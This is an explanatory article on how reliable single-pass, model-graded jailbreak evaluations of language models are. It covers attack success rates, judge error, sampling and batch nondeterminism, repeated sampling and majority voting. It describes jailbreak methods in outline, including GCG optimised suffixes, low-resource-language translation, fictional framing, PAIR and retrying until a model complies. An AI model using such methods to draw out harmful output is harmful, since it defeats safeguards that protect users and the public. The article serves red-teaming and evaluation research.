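# How reliable is single-pass, model-graded evaluation of language models, and what must replace it where security is at stake?

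## What is a single-pass, model-graded evaluation?

In a single-pass, model-graded evaluation, a language model (the target model) answers each question once, and a second model (the judge) grades each answer once. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to follow instructions but to refuse some, such as requests for malware or help with fraud, and these evaluations measure how often the models fail to refuse. The usual headline result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts for which the judge labels the target model's answer as compliant.

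The format is cheap and quick, and most published research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) relies on some version of it. Developers also run such tests before they release a model, and a mistaken pass at that stage has far worse consequences than one in a research comparison.

### The pipeline

A test starts with a set of prompts that a well-behaved model should refuse. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour, 400 in text and 110 that include an image. They drew on four developers' usage policies and tried to leave out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. Sets typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, according to *Position*, a critique of current safety testing by Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026).

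The tester can send these prompts unchanged or first apply an attack, a procedure that changes the prompt to make the model more likely to comply. Some attacks translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, or wrap it in a science-fiction story. Others are closer to numerical optimisation. For example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target model's parameters to search for a string of characters that makes an affirmative answer more likely when added to the request.

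The target model then writes a response, which depends on settings that the tester controls. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses words. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and filters may block the prompt or the response. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), which covers 11 recent models, used a temperature of 0.7 with no system prompt and no filters, so that any refusal would come from the model's own training. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the target model generates could shift ASR by up to 30% when the grader only looks for refusal phrases, and they fixed the number at 512.

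Next the judge reads the response, usually with the original request, and returns a verdict. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the target model's response and G is the harmful goal. The judge's criteria therefore determine what counts as success, and two reasonable judges can use different criteria. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the behaviour, because they wanted to separate a model's willingness from its skill. Under their criteria, a program for recording keystrokes counts even if its code has errors. A tester who cares whether the attacker gets working code might well score the same program as a failure.

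Finally the harness, the software that runs all this, turns the verdicts into one number. For n prompts,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(q_i, y_i)$$

where q_i is a prompt, y_i is the response to it, and J is 1 if the judge counts the response as a success and 0 if it does not. Names and details vary. *Beyond Binary Labels*, for example, reports an "unsafe rate", the share of responses that trigger at least one unsafe item on a rubric with no exemption to excuse it.

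### One response and one verdict are separate choices

"Single-pass" means that the tester collects one response per prompt and asks for one verdict per response. The tester can change either number without changing the other.

A score can change between runs because the target model responds differently or because the judge grades differently, and if a harness keeps only the final percentage, there is no way to tell which happened. Grading one response ten times would show only how much the judge's grades vary. Collecting ten responses to the same prompt and grading each once would show how much the target model's behaviour varies, but the result would also include any inconsistency in the judge's grading.

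Under greedy decoding, a model always takes the most probable next token, so in principle a second run returns the same text and there is no reason to collect more than one response. Mazeika and colleagues followed earlier work in adopting greedy decoding for efficiency. Beyer and colleagues describe it as the dominant setup in research on attacks, but object to it because public chatbots choose their words with some randomness. A user who asks again can get a different answer, and the greedy response is only one of many that the model could have given.

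An attacker can also put a lot of effort into a prompt that gets only one response. Beyer and colleagues distinguish "single-trial" attacks, which perfect a prompt and then test only the finished version, from "many-trial" attacks, which collect and grade responses until one succeeds or the budget runs out. GCG, usually a single-trial attack, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model at its default settings before it produces the one response that is graded. PAIR, a many-trial attack in which another language model keeps revising the request, takes up to 60 responses from the target model. These attacks measure different things, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats single-attempt and multi-attempt robustness as separate indicators. Relying on one verdict per response is also riskier in many-trial attacks, because the judge has another chance to flag a harmless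 response each time one is added.

### From human graders to automatic ones

Human judgement remains the standard against which researchers check every other grader. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank chatbots by how much people liked their answers. They found human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", so they tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

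Safety researchers were meanwhile building their own graders, and their results were no longer comparable. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work when they published HarmBench as a common standard in February 2024. That same month, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts with its own grader, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translates the request into Scots Gaelic, but the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

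Automatic grading won out because it is much cheaper than human grading. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. Running and grading a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts, roughly 3,750 responses, cost them less than $1 and took about 15 minutes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A team that changes its model every week can afford model grading after each change, but could hardly afford human labels that often.

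Three kinds of automatic grader are in common use.

In **refusal-phrase matching**, the harness searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But it only detects the absence of a familiar refusal, so it counts gibberish and other unhelpful responses as successes.

**A trained classifier** is a model, often fairly small, that has learned from labelled examples to sort responses into successes and failures. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further over several rounds on cases where its classification differed from GPT-4's. Anyone can download the finished classifier and keep using the same version, whereas a commercial model can change without notice. They also supplied a second classifier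 for researchers to use while developing attacks, because an attack tuned against a grader will look stronger than it is when the same grader scores it.

**A general model with a rubric.** Here the tester trains nothing and writes grading instructions instead. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge in general as a function of the samples to be graded and an evaluation context, which holds the instructions, the criteria and sometimes worked examples. The judge may grade one sample by itself or compare several; the safety tests described here do the former. StrongREJECT's rubric asks whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing. The judge gives the last two marks from 1 to 5, the harness rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and

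$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal therefore scores zero whatever else it contains. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, the average of the rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5. To calculate an ASR, the tester must still choose a cut-off, and this response would count as a successful attack with a cut-off of 0.5 but not 0.7.

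The choice of grader can largely determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with one grader of each kind. Refusal matching counted translation into low-resource languages as successful in 96.0% of cases, a trained classifier in 62.7%, and a general model with the StrongREJECT rubric in 2.7%. The researchers also read the 50 responses that a scoring model had selected from one target, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

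Which grader was stricter depended on the attack. For the science-fiction attack it was the classifier, which found no successes while the rubric found 37.3%. The study is small, its results are not presented as statistically significant, and the three procedures differed in how they handled several responses to one request. Without human labels for each response, these figures can't show how often each grader erred. Still, sampling noise could not produce the gap between 144 successes out of 150 under one grader and 4 out of 150 under another.

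### Measuring the judge

Since the judge determines the score, testers need to describe its mistakes, usually by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Chao and colleagues did this for six graders on 300 pairs of prompts and responses. Three experts labelled 200 of the pairs, and the majority label was used. The other 100 were benign examples chosen because they resembled harmful ones. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B, a general model with custom instructions, with counts calculated from the published error rates.

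| | Judge flags the response | Judge passes the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 104 | 6 | 110 |
| Truly harmless | 22 | 168 | 190 |
| Total | 126 | 174 | 300 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, here 104 of 110 (94.5%). *Specificity* is the share of truly harmless responses that it passes, here 168 of 190 (88.4%). *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, here 104 of 126 (82.5%). The judge flags 42% of this sample, while human labelers judged 36.7% of it harmful.

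Unlike sensitivity and specificity, precision depends on how common harmful responses are as well as on the judge. Suppose the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded 1,000 responses of which only 10 were harmful. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 115 harmless ones, so its precision would drop to roughly 8%. A judge's precision on a balanced sample is therefore a poor guide to its precision on a model that rarely produces harmful responses.

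### When a test becomes a security test

Zheng and colleagues were ranking chatbots, and for that purpose an imperfect judge can be good enough. The result is an average over many answers, so if the judge's occasional errors favour neither chatbot, they partly cancel and the better chatbot will usually still rank higher. The questions don't change in response to the answers, and misplacing a chatbot by one rank does little harm. In *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish ordinary evaluation, which measures accuracy and fluency under controlled conditions, from safety evaluation, which must also test whether behaviour holds up under adversarial conditions.

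An attacker chooses the prompts and can try again after a refusal. Because they need only one prompt to work, the model's average behavior doesn't matter to them. Any claim about security therefore needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have and how many attempts they can make. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with no access to the target must develop the attack on another model and hope it transfers. One with query access can send prompts and read the replies, and one with parameter access can compute directly on the model's internals, as GCG does. The JailbreakBench leaderboard lists both the threat model and the average number of queries. Beyer and colleagues point out, however, that a provider could limit repeated attempts by noticing and filtering a stream of near-identical prompts.

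Rare failures matter when people can retry. One bad answer in a thousand is alarming if that answer is a usable plan for a serious crime and the person who wants it can ask a thousand times, even though a chatbot with that failure rate is good by most standards. Testing one response per prompt will seldom catch such a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that drawing 10,000 responses per prompt raised the number of prompts with at least one harmful response by a factor of 6 to 60.

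The last difference is that a pass may permit deployment. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open multilingual models, contrasts performance benchmarks, which serve as general proxies, with security evaluations, where a single risk that is both likely and severe can block a release. The models' developers run standard safety benchmarks on each candidate, then a manual evaluation that can stop the release. They also give outside testers early access. In an organisation without such a later stage, the release decision depends much more on the benchmark score.

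Not every test with harmful prompts is a security test. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method reduces compliance at all may need only a small comparison. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing counterarguments to their position, that small prompt sets speed up research and suffice when the effect is large. They cite work that used only 50 prompts to show very high success rates for tailored attacks. The problem arises when someone uses a number from such a comparison to decide whether to release a model.

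### A worked example: 20 flags in 400 prompts

In a hypothetical but typical evaluation, a developer sends a target model 400 harmful prompts, the number of text prompts in HarmBench. The model responds once to each prompt, and the judge grades each response once. The judge flags 20 responses, so the developer reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 20/400, or 5%.

As a description of that run the figure is correct. Someone who has to decide whether to release the model would want to know a good deal more:

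- If the developer repeated the test with nothing changed, would the judge flag 20 responses again, and would they be the same 20?
- How many of the 20 would a careful human call harmful? How many harmful responses are there among the 380 that the judge passed?
- Would the verdicts change if the same content came in different words, or with a disclaimer on top?
- Could the developer correct the 5% with the help of a human-labelled sample, and how far could anyone trust the correction?
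- On how many of the 400 prompts would the model comply at least once if an attacker asked ten times, or a thousand?
- Does the figure apply to the model behind its provider's filters, or to downloadable parameters that a user can alter?
- For which prompts could the developer check success directly, for instance by running the code, with no model's opinion involved?
- What rate would have been too high, and did anyone fix that threshold before seeing the result?

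## Does the same test give the same result twice?

The same test usually does not give exactly the same result twice. If the developer in the worked example repeated the test with nothing changed, the judge might flag 17 or 24 responses instead of 20, and some of the flags would fall on different prompts. A single-pass score depends on chance in three ways. The developer could have drawn a different 400 prompts from all the harmful requests that people might send, the target model could have answered the same prompt differently, and the judge could have graded the same answer differently.

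Rerunning the test with the same prompts shows only how much responses and verdicts vary by chance. The choice of prompts also matters if the developer wants to describe how the model handles harmful requests in general, and most readers will assume an ASR of 5% describes that.

### What the interval around 5% covers

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. One standard version, the Wilson interval, works well for small percentages. For an observed share p̂ among n prompts it is

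$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a model is flagged on 20 of 400 prompts, or 5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. A competing model flagged on 7% of another 400 prompts might therefore be no worse. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many prompts. With 1,600 prompts and the same 5% rate, it would still run from 4.0% to 6.2%.

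The formula treats the prompts as a random sample, but benchmark prompts aren't one. Researchers write or select them, and may include many on one topic and none on another. The interval doesn't account for the kinds of request they left out.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a score into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the different answers a model gives to a fixed question. A model-graded test needs a further term for the judge. With n prompts, m responses to each prompt and k verdicts on each response,

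$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{verdict}}}{nmk}$$

Adding prompts shrinks every term, adding responses shrinks every term except the prompt term, and adding verdicts shrinks only the last term. Single-pass evaluation sets both m and k to 1.

The interval of 3.3% to 7.6% already includes all of this randomness, because each of the 400 verdicts depends on which prompt was chosen, how the model responded and how the judge graded the response. But with only one response per prompt, we can't tell how much each contributed. Suppose two models both score 5%. Model A complies with the same 20 prompts every time and refuses the other 380, and the judge always grades it the same way, so a rerun would reproduce the result exactly. Model B has a 5% chance of producing a flagged response to any prompt. A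 rerun of model B would usually give between 12 and 28 flags, and on average only one of the original 20 prompts would be flagged again. A developer could repair model A by studying its 20 flagged prompts, but would learn little from studying model B's, because any other prompt was just as likely to be flagged.

Comparing two versions of one model is easier than estimating an absolute rate. A prompt that is difficult for one version is often difficult for the other, so much of the prompt error cancels when both answer the same prompts and the tester compares their results prompt by prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends paired comparison for this reason.

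### How often does a model change its answer?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 configurations, using four temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and five random seeds (numbers that start off the random choices) at each temperature. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The October 2026 version of the paper has different figures from the first, so older citations may not match it.

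Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its 20 responses did not all receive the same label. By this definition, 18.4% of prompts flipped for Gemma 3 12B and 27.7% for Qwen 3 8B, with the other two models in between. This definition is strict because a single partial answer among 19 refusals counts as a flip. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, the average flip rate over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Merging them with full compliances instead gave 17.8%. The share of prompts on which fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label was between 6.7% and 12.0%.

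A single-pass tester needs to know how often one response would give the wrong impression. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common label among the 20 responses 92.5% of the time. At that rate, about 30 prompts in a test of 400 would get a label other than the model's usual one. The effect on the overall ASR would be smaller, because some of those labels would be too harsh and others too lenient.

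Results were much less consistent at higher temperatures. Larsen found that single responses agreed with the majority at the same temperature 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three responses per prompt, agreement was 97.4% at a temperature of 0.3, but only 94.8% at 1.0.

Some of this instability has little to do with security. Copyright requests, such as those for the text of a book, dominated the most unstable cases. Larsen identified 112 of them by keyword, and 89.3% fell below the threshold of 16 matching responses in 20, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The hacking figure is more worrying than the copyright figure. A model's developers may not have settled whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful, so inconsistent responses to copyright requests are not surprising.

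Some flips also came from the judge. Larsen found prompts for which a model had produced byte-identical text five times at temperature 0, and checked whether the labels matched. They differed for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama but for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, and possibly more, because the check works only where the texts are identical. No people labelled the responses, so the reference label is only the label the judge gave most often.

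It is also unclear how far these rates apply to larger models. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which analysed the variance in chatbot scores, found that more capable models varied less from one response to the next. An undated Aithos Foundation report on temperature and safety found that Claude and GPT models had almost no violations at any temperature tested. Larsen's percentages are best read as evidence about small open-weight models.

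### A hundred responses to each prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and repeated them far more often. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where testers stress a component so that its faults appear sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts across 18 risk categories from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, and collected 100 responses to each at temperature 0, with fewer at 0.5 and 0.8. The target models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, and GPT-4o-mini graded each response once.

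With three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

Those rates include many answers that weren't harmful, because Broadwater counts as a failure anything that the judge did not label safe and coherent, including gibberish and answers that hedge or discuss the topic academically without explicitly refusing. Gibberish accounted for most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures and hedging for most of Gemma 3N's. If only harmful responses count, the rates fall to 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma 3N. Gemma 3N's rate is still about four times as high, but an estimate of harmful answers per 100,000 queries would be far too high if it were based on the broader rates.

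The number of responses can't explain the whole contrast with the earlier scores either. Averaging over 100 responses instead of three makes an estimate more precise, but it shouldn't systematically raise or lower it. Broadwater's scale gives half a mark to an answer that hedges, so the labels on Gemma 3N's 100 responses per prompt imply a score of about 0.88. The three-response test gave 0.978 on the same prompts at the same temperature. A gap that large suggests the two tests also differed in how they graded or combined the responses.

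Repetition does reliably uncover prompts that fail only occasionally. For every model, a smaller share of prompts had no failures under repeated sampling, as expected when each prompt has more chances to fail. Repeated sampling is also fairly cheap. Broadwater estimates that 50 responses to each of 225 prompts would cost about $0.95 per model, including grading, compared with $0.06 for three responses per prompt. Failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt.

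### Why temperature 0 does not ensure identical output

Greedy decoding often gives different text from run to run, although it should give the same text every time. In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Depending on the model, the label changed between runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts.

The clearest explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post that Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. It starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to so large a number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Language models perform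 enormous numbers of additions to produce each token.

Rounding alone would not make results vary if the order of operations never changed. He and his colleagues found that the main cause of the variation was not which core finishes first on the parallel processors that run these models, although engineers had often blamed this. The researchers got exactly the same result each time they repeated a matrix multiplication on the same data, and the operations a model needs to generate text generally do not depend on which core finishes first.

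The order changes because servers save time by running requests that arrive together through the model as one batch. The size of the batch affects how the low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums. A user's prompt may share a batch with three other requests at one moment and thirty at the next, so the rounding will differ slightly. Most of the time this has no visible effect. But if two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token.

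To see how often this happens, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the kernels so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The new kernels are slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of their two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the problem and describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models,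 added the same fix. Testers who run an open-weight model can therefore now get reproducible output if they accept slower runs, but those who send prompts to a company's server depend on what that company has installed.

### How much do batch effects matter for refusals?

Batch effects can change a detail in the text, such as a birthplace, but the best evidence so far suggests that they rarely change a safety outcome. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts under different batch conditions with greedy decoding and counted any change of label between two conditions as a flip. The prompts included harmful requests and ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, to show whether refusals were especially fragile or the output was unstable in general.

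In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the automatic scorer recorded flips on 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then had a person read 63 of the apparent flips. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and the other 46 were scorer errors, such as when a model had refused both times in different words. The corrected flip rate was about 0.16%, or less than one prompt in a test of 400.

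A larger experiment with 15 models found flip rates between zero and 2.39%, and no sign that safety items flipped more often than others. Changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the dangerous change from refusal to compliance (159 against 81). Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases from the first experiment. The standard software produced 22 flips, and the same software with batch-invariant kernels produced none, which supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation.

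Larsen found flip rates of 5% to 12% at the same temperature partly because the study counted any disagreement among five runs, used three labels instead of two for most safety outcomes, and relied on a judge that itself ran at a temperature of 1.0. Kadadekar's human check is probably the most important difference. It removed almost three quarters of the apparent flips in Kadadekar's sample, and nobody has done the same for Larsen's. The correction rests on one reviewer and some very small models, but it is still a good reason not to treat every changed label as a changed decision by the target model, and to worry more about temperature than about batching.

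### Is greedy decoding a fair test of a deployed model?

Greedy decoding is useful to a tester because one response is nearly enough, going by Larsen's figure of 98.7%. It also reduces the noise a developer sees when comparing two versions of a model.

That figure shows only that greedy responses agree with each other, not that they resemble what users will see. Suppose that, for some prompt, a model has a 60% chance of starting with a refusal and a 40% chance of starting to comply. Because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, the model will refuse essentially every time, and the tester will record a stable pass that misses the 40%. At a temperature of 1.0, four users in ten will get an answer that starts to comply.

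The bias can also go the other way, because a model whose most probable response is harmful may sometimes refuse when its choices are more random. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates barely changed. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1.0, although Larsen suspects that some of those responses had become less coherent. Raising the temperature makes responses to individual prompts less predictable, but does not always make a model more dangerous on average.

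To support a claim about a deployed model, the tester should therefore use the deployed settings and collect several responses. Kadadekar likewise recommends testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels that users will get. Greedy decoding remains useful for quickly checking whether a change has broken something, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often users will receive harmful answers, unless the product uses it.

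Testers can set the judge's temperature as low as possible without making the test less realistic, because users never see the judge's output.

### Would the judge return the same verdict?

Testers do not always take that precaution. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source harness from Japan's AI Safety Institute, and found that it set neither a temperature nor a seed when calling its judge, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applied without any warning. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, verdicts differed between identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs.

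Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent but did not fully solve the problem. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers and found that 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still gave inconsistent verdicts under greedy decoding. Seven borderline items are enough to prove that the problem exists in a real safety harness, but not to estimate how many verdicts it would change in a full test, where most responses may be clear refusals. Some newer models also no longer let the user set a temperature.

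*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives a better idea of the typical case. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 judge models which response was safer in each of 2,303 pairs, and repeated the test at temperature 0. Most of the judges were almost perfectly consistent, but Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their answers from one run to the next. These are older models, and the larger ones were not more consistent.

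The most detailed study of repeated verdicts, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), covers the quality of answers, not their safety. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, judging each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the majority verdict on the same pair, averaged 13.6% but varied widely between tasks. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge 8 of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20%.

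At temperature 0 the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but answer order seems at least as likely a cause. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would show a flip rate of about 50% with no randomness. Answer order can't affect a safety judge that grades one response by itself. Yagubyan also deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which makes the study a stress test. For both reasons, the 13.6% figure should not be applied to safety verdicts.

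Since each of these studies measures something different under a similar name, their percentages need their definitions beside them.

| Study | What the researchers repeated | What counts as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 20 responses per prompt at four temperatures | Any difference among the 20 labels | 18–28% of prompts |
| Kadadekar | One prompt under different batch conditions, temperature 0 | A different label between two conditions | 0.51% of safety items, about 0.16% after human review |
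| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | One verdict on each pair of responses, temperature 0 | A difference between two runs | Near zero for most judges, 3.1–5.7% for three |
| Yagubyan | 50 verdicts on one pair of answers, temperature 1.0 | A verdict that differs from the majority | 13.6% of verdicts |

Larsen would count a prompt with 19 refusals and one compliance as one flipped prompt, but Yagubyan's formula would give it a flip rate of only 5%.

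How much a judge's noise matters also depends on how its scores are used. In an appendix, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.0, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended ranking stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. Such noise does little damage to a ranking based on averages, but more when a harness records a pass or a fail by comparing a single score with a cut-off.

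### What voting can and cannot fix

The natural remedy for a wavering judge is to ask it several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that a majority of five is right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}$$

For p = 0.8, the probabilities of getting three, four and five correct verdicts out of five are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328. The majority is therefore right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single verdict. With eleven verdicts, it would be right almost 99% of the time.

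Real judges improve more slowly than this because their errors are concentrated in a few difficult items. In Yagubyan's study, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. If every item had been equally difficult, three votes would have raised that to about 95%, but it took 11. Easy items needed at most three votes, while hard ones did not reach 95% even with 50. A tester can save money by asking for two or three verdicts on every response and spending the rest of the budget on responses where those verdicts disagree.

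Extra responses may be more useful than extra verdicts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which does not test safety, collected three independent responses to each query and graded each response repeatedly. For every model, the variance from new responses was about 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from new verdicts, and it concluded that further responses were a better use of the evaluation budget. The ratio may differ for safety tests, but a small pilot with a few responses and a few verdicts per response would measure it.

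A majority vote makes sense for repeated verdicts on a fixed text, which either meets the judge's criteria or does not, but it should not be used to combine a model's responses. A model that complies in two responses out of five has no single correct label, and a majority vote would record it as refusing. Larsen's reference label has this drawback. For a security test, the harness should keep the count of two in five, since an attacker needs only one compliant response.

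Voting also works only if the judge is more often right than wrong. If it grades a certain kind of response correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time and a majority of eleven about 25%. If it always mistakes a polite introduction for a refusal, all five verdicts will be wrong and the tester will see perfect consistency.

Errors that persist across reruns appear to be larger than random ones. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the variation across ten runs of one judge with the differences between three judges, which were two to four times as large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in safety ratings across 12 hazard categories. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove such errors. *Are We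 on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' inconsistency in comparing pairs of answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. When two judges are each consistent but disagree, more votes from either won't show which is right, so the tester needs labels from people.

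## Do judges agree with careful human labels?

Judges agree with people well on some sets of responses and hardly better than chance on others. In early studies, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, and the Llama-3-70B judge agreed with them 91% of the time in JailbreakBench. Taken alone, these results made it reasonable to treat a good judge as a cheap substitute for a person.

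Later studies tested judges on responses that various attacks had elicited from various models, and the judges did far worse on some of them. Both sets of results can be correct, because a judge's measured accuracy depends on the mix of responses it grades. Almost any judge can recognise a flat refusal, but many struggle with an answer that partly complies and adds a disclaimer.

### How a validated judge loses accuracy

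A distribution shift is a difference between the material researchers used to validate a judge and the material it now grades. In a safety test, a change in the attack, the target model or the category of harm can each cause one.

An attack can change the form of a response as well as its content. Optimised strings such as GCG's may make the target model produce garbled text, and other attacks lead it to answer inside a story or a historical account. Developers who checked a judge on plain answers may have tested it on few responses of either kind. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that even the style of a response can increase a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points.

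The target model matters too, because models differ in how they write. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to check two judges on conversations in which an attacker works towards a harmful request over several messages. One judge was a small GPT model with grading instructions, and the other was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

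| Target model | GPT judge | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 13% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 79% |

The GPT judge agreed with human labels on 91% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses but only 13% of those from DeepSeek's model. A tester who validated the judge only on GPT-4.1-mini would have had no reason to expect such a drop. The judge never flagged a DeepSeek response that people considered harmless, so all its disagreements there were harmful responses that it passed. At least 87% of those DeepSeek responses were therefore harmful, and a judge that flagged every one would have agreed with people more often than Llama Guard, which agreed on 77%.

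For this reason researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the DeepSeek responses, kappa was 0.01 for the GPT judge and 0.15 for Llama Guard.

Errors like these can move a model from one end of a ranking to the other. On the full benchmark with one attempt per prompt, the GPT judge gave DeepSeek's model the lowest ASR of the five target models (27%), while Llama Guard gave it the highest (83%).

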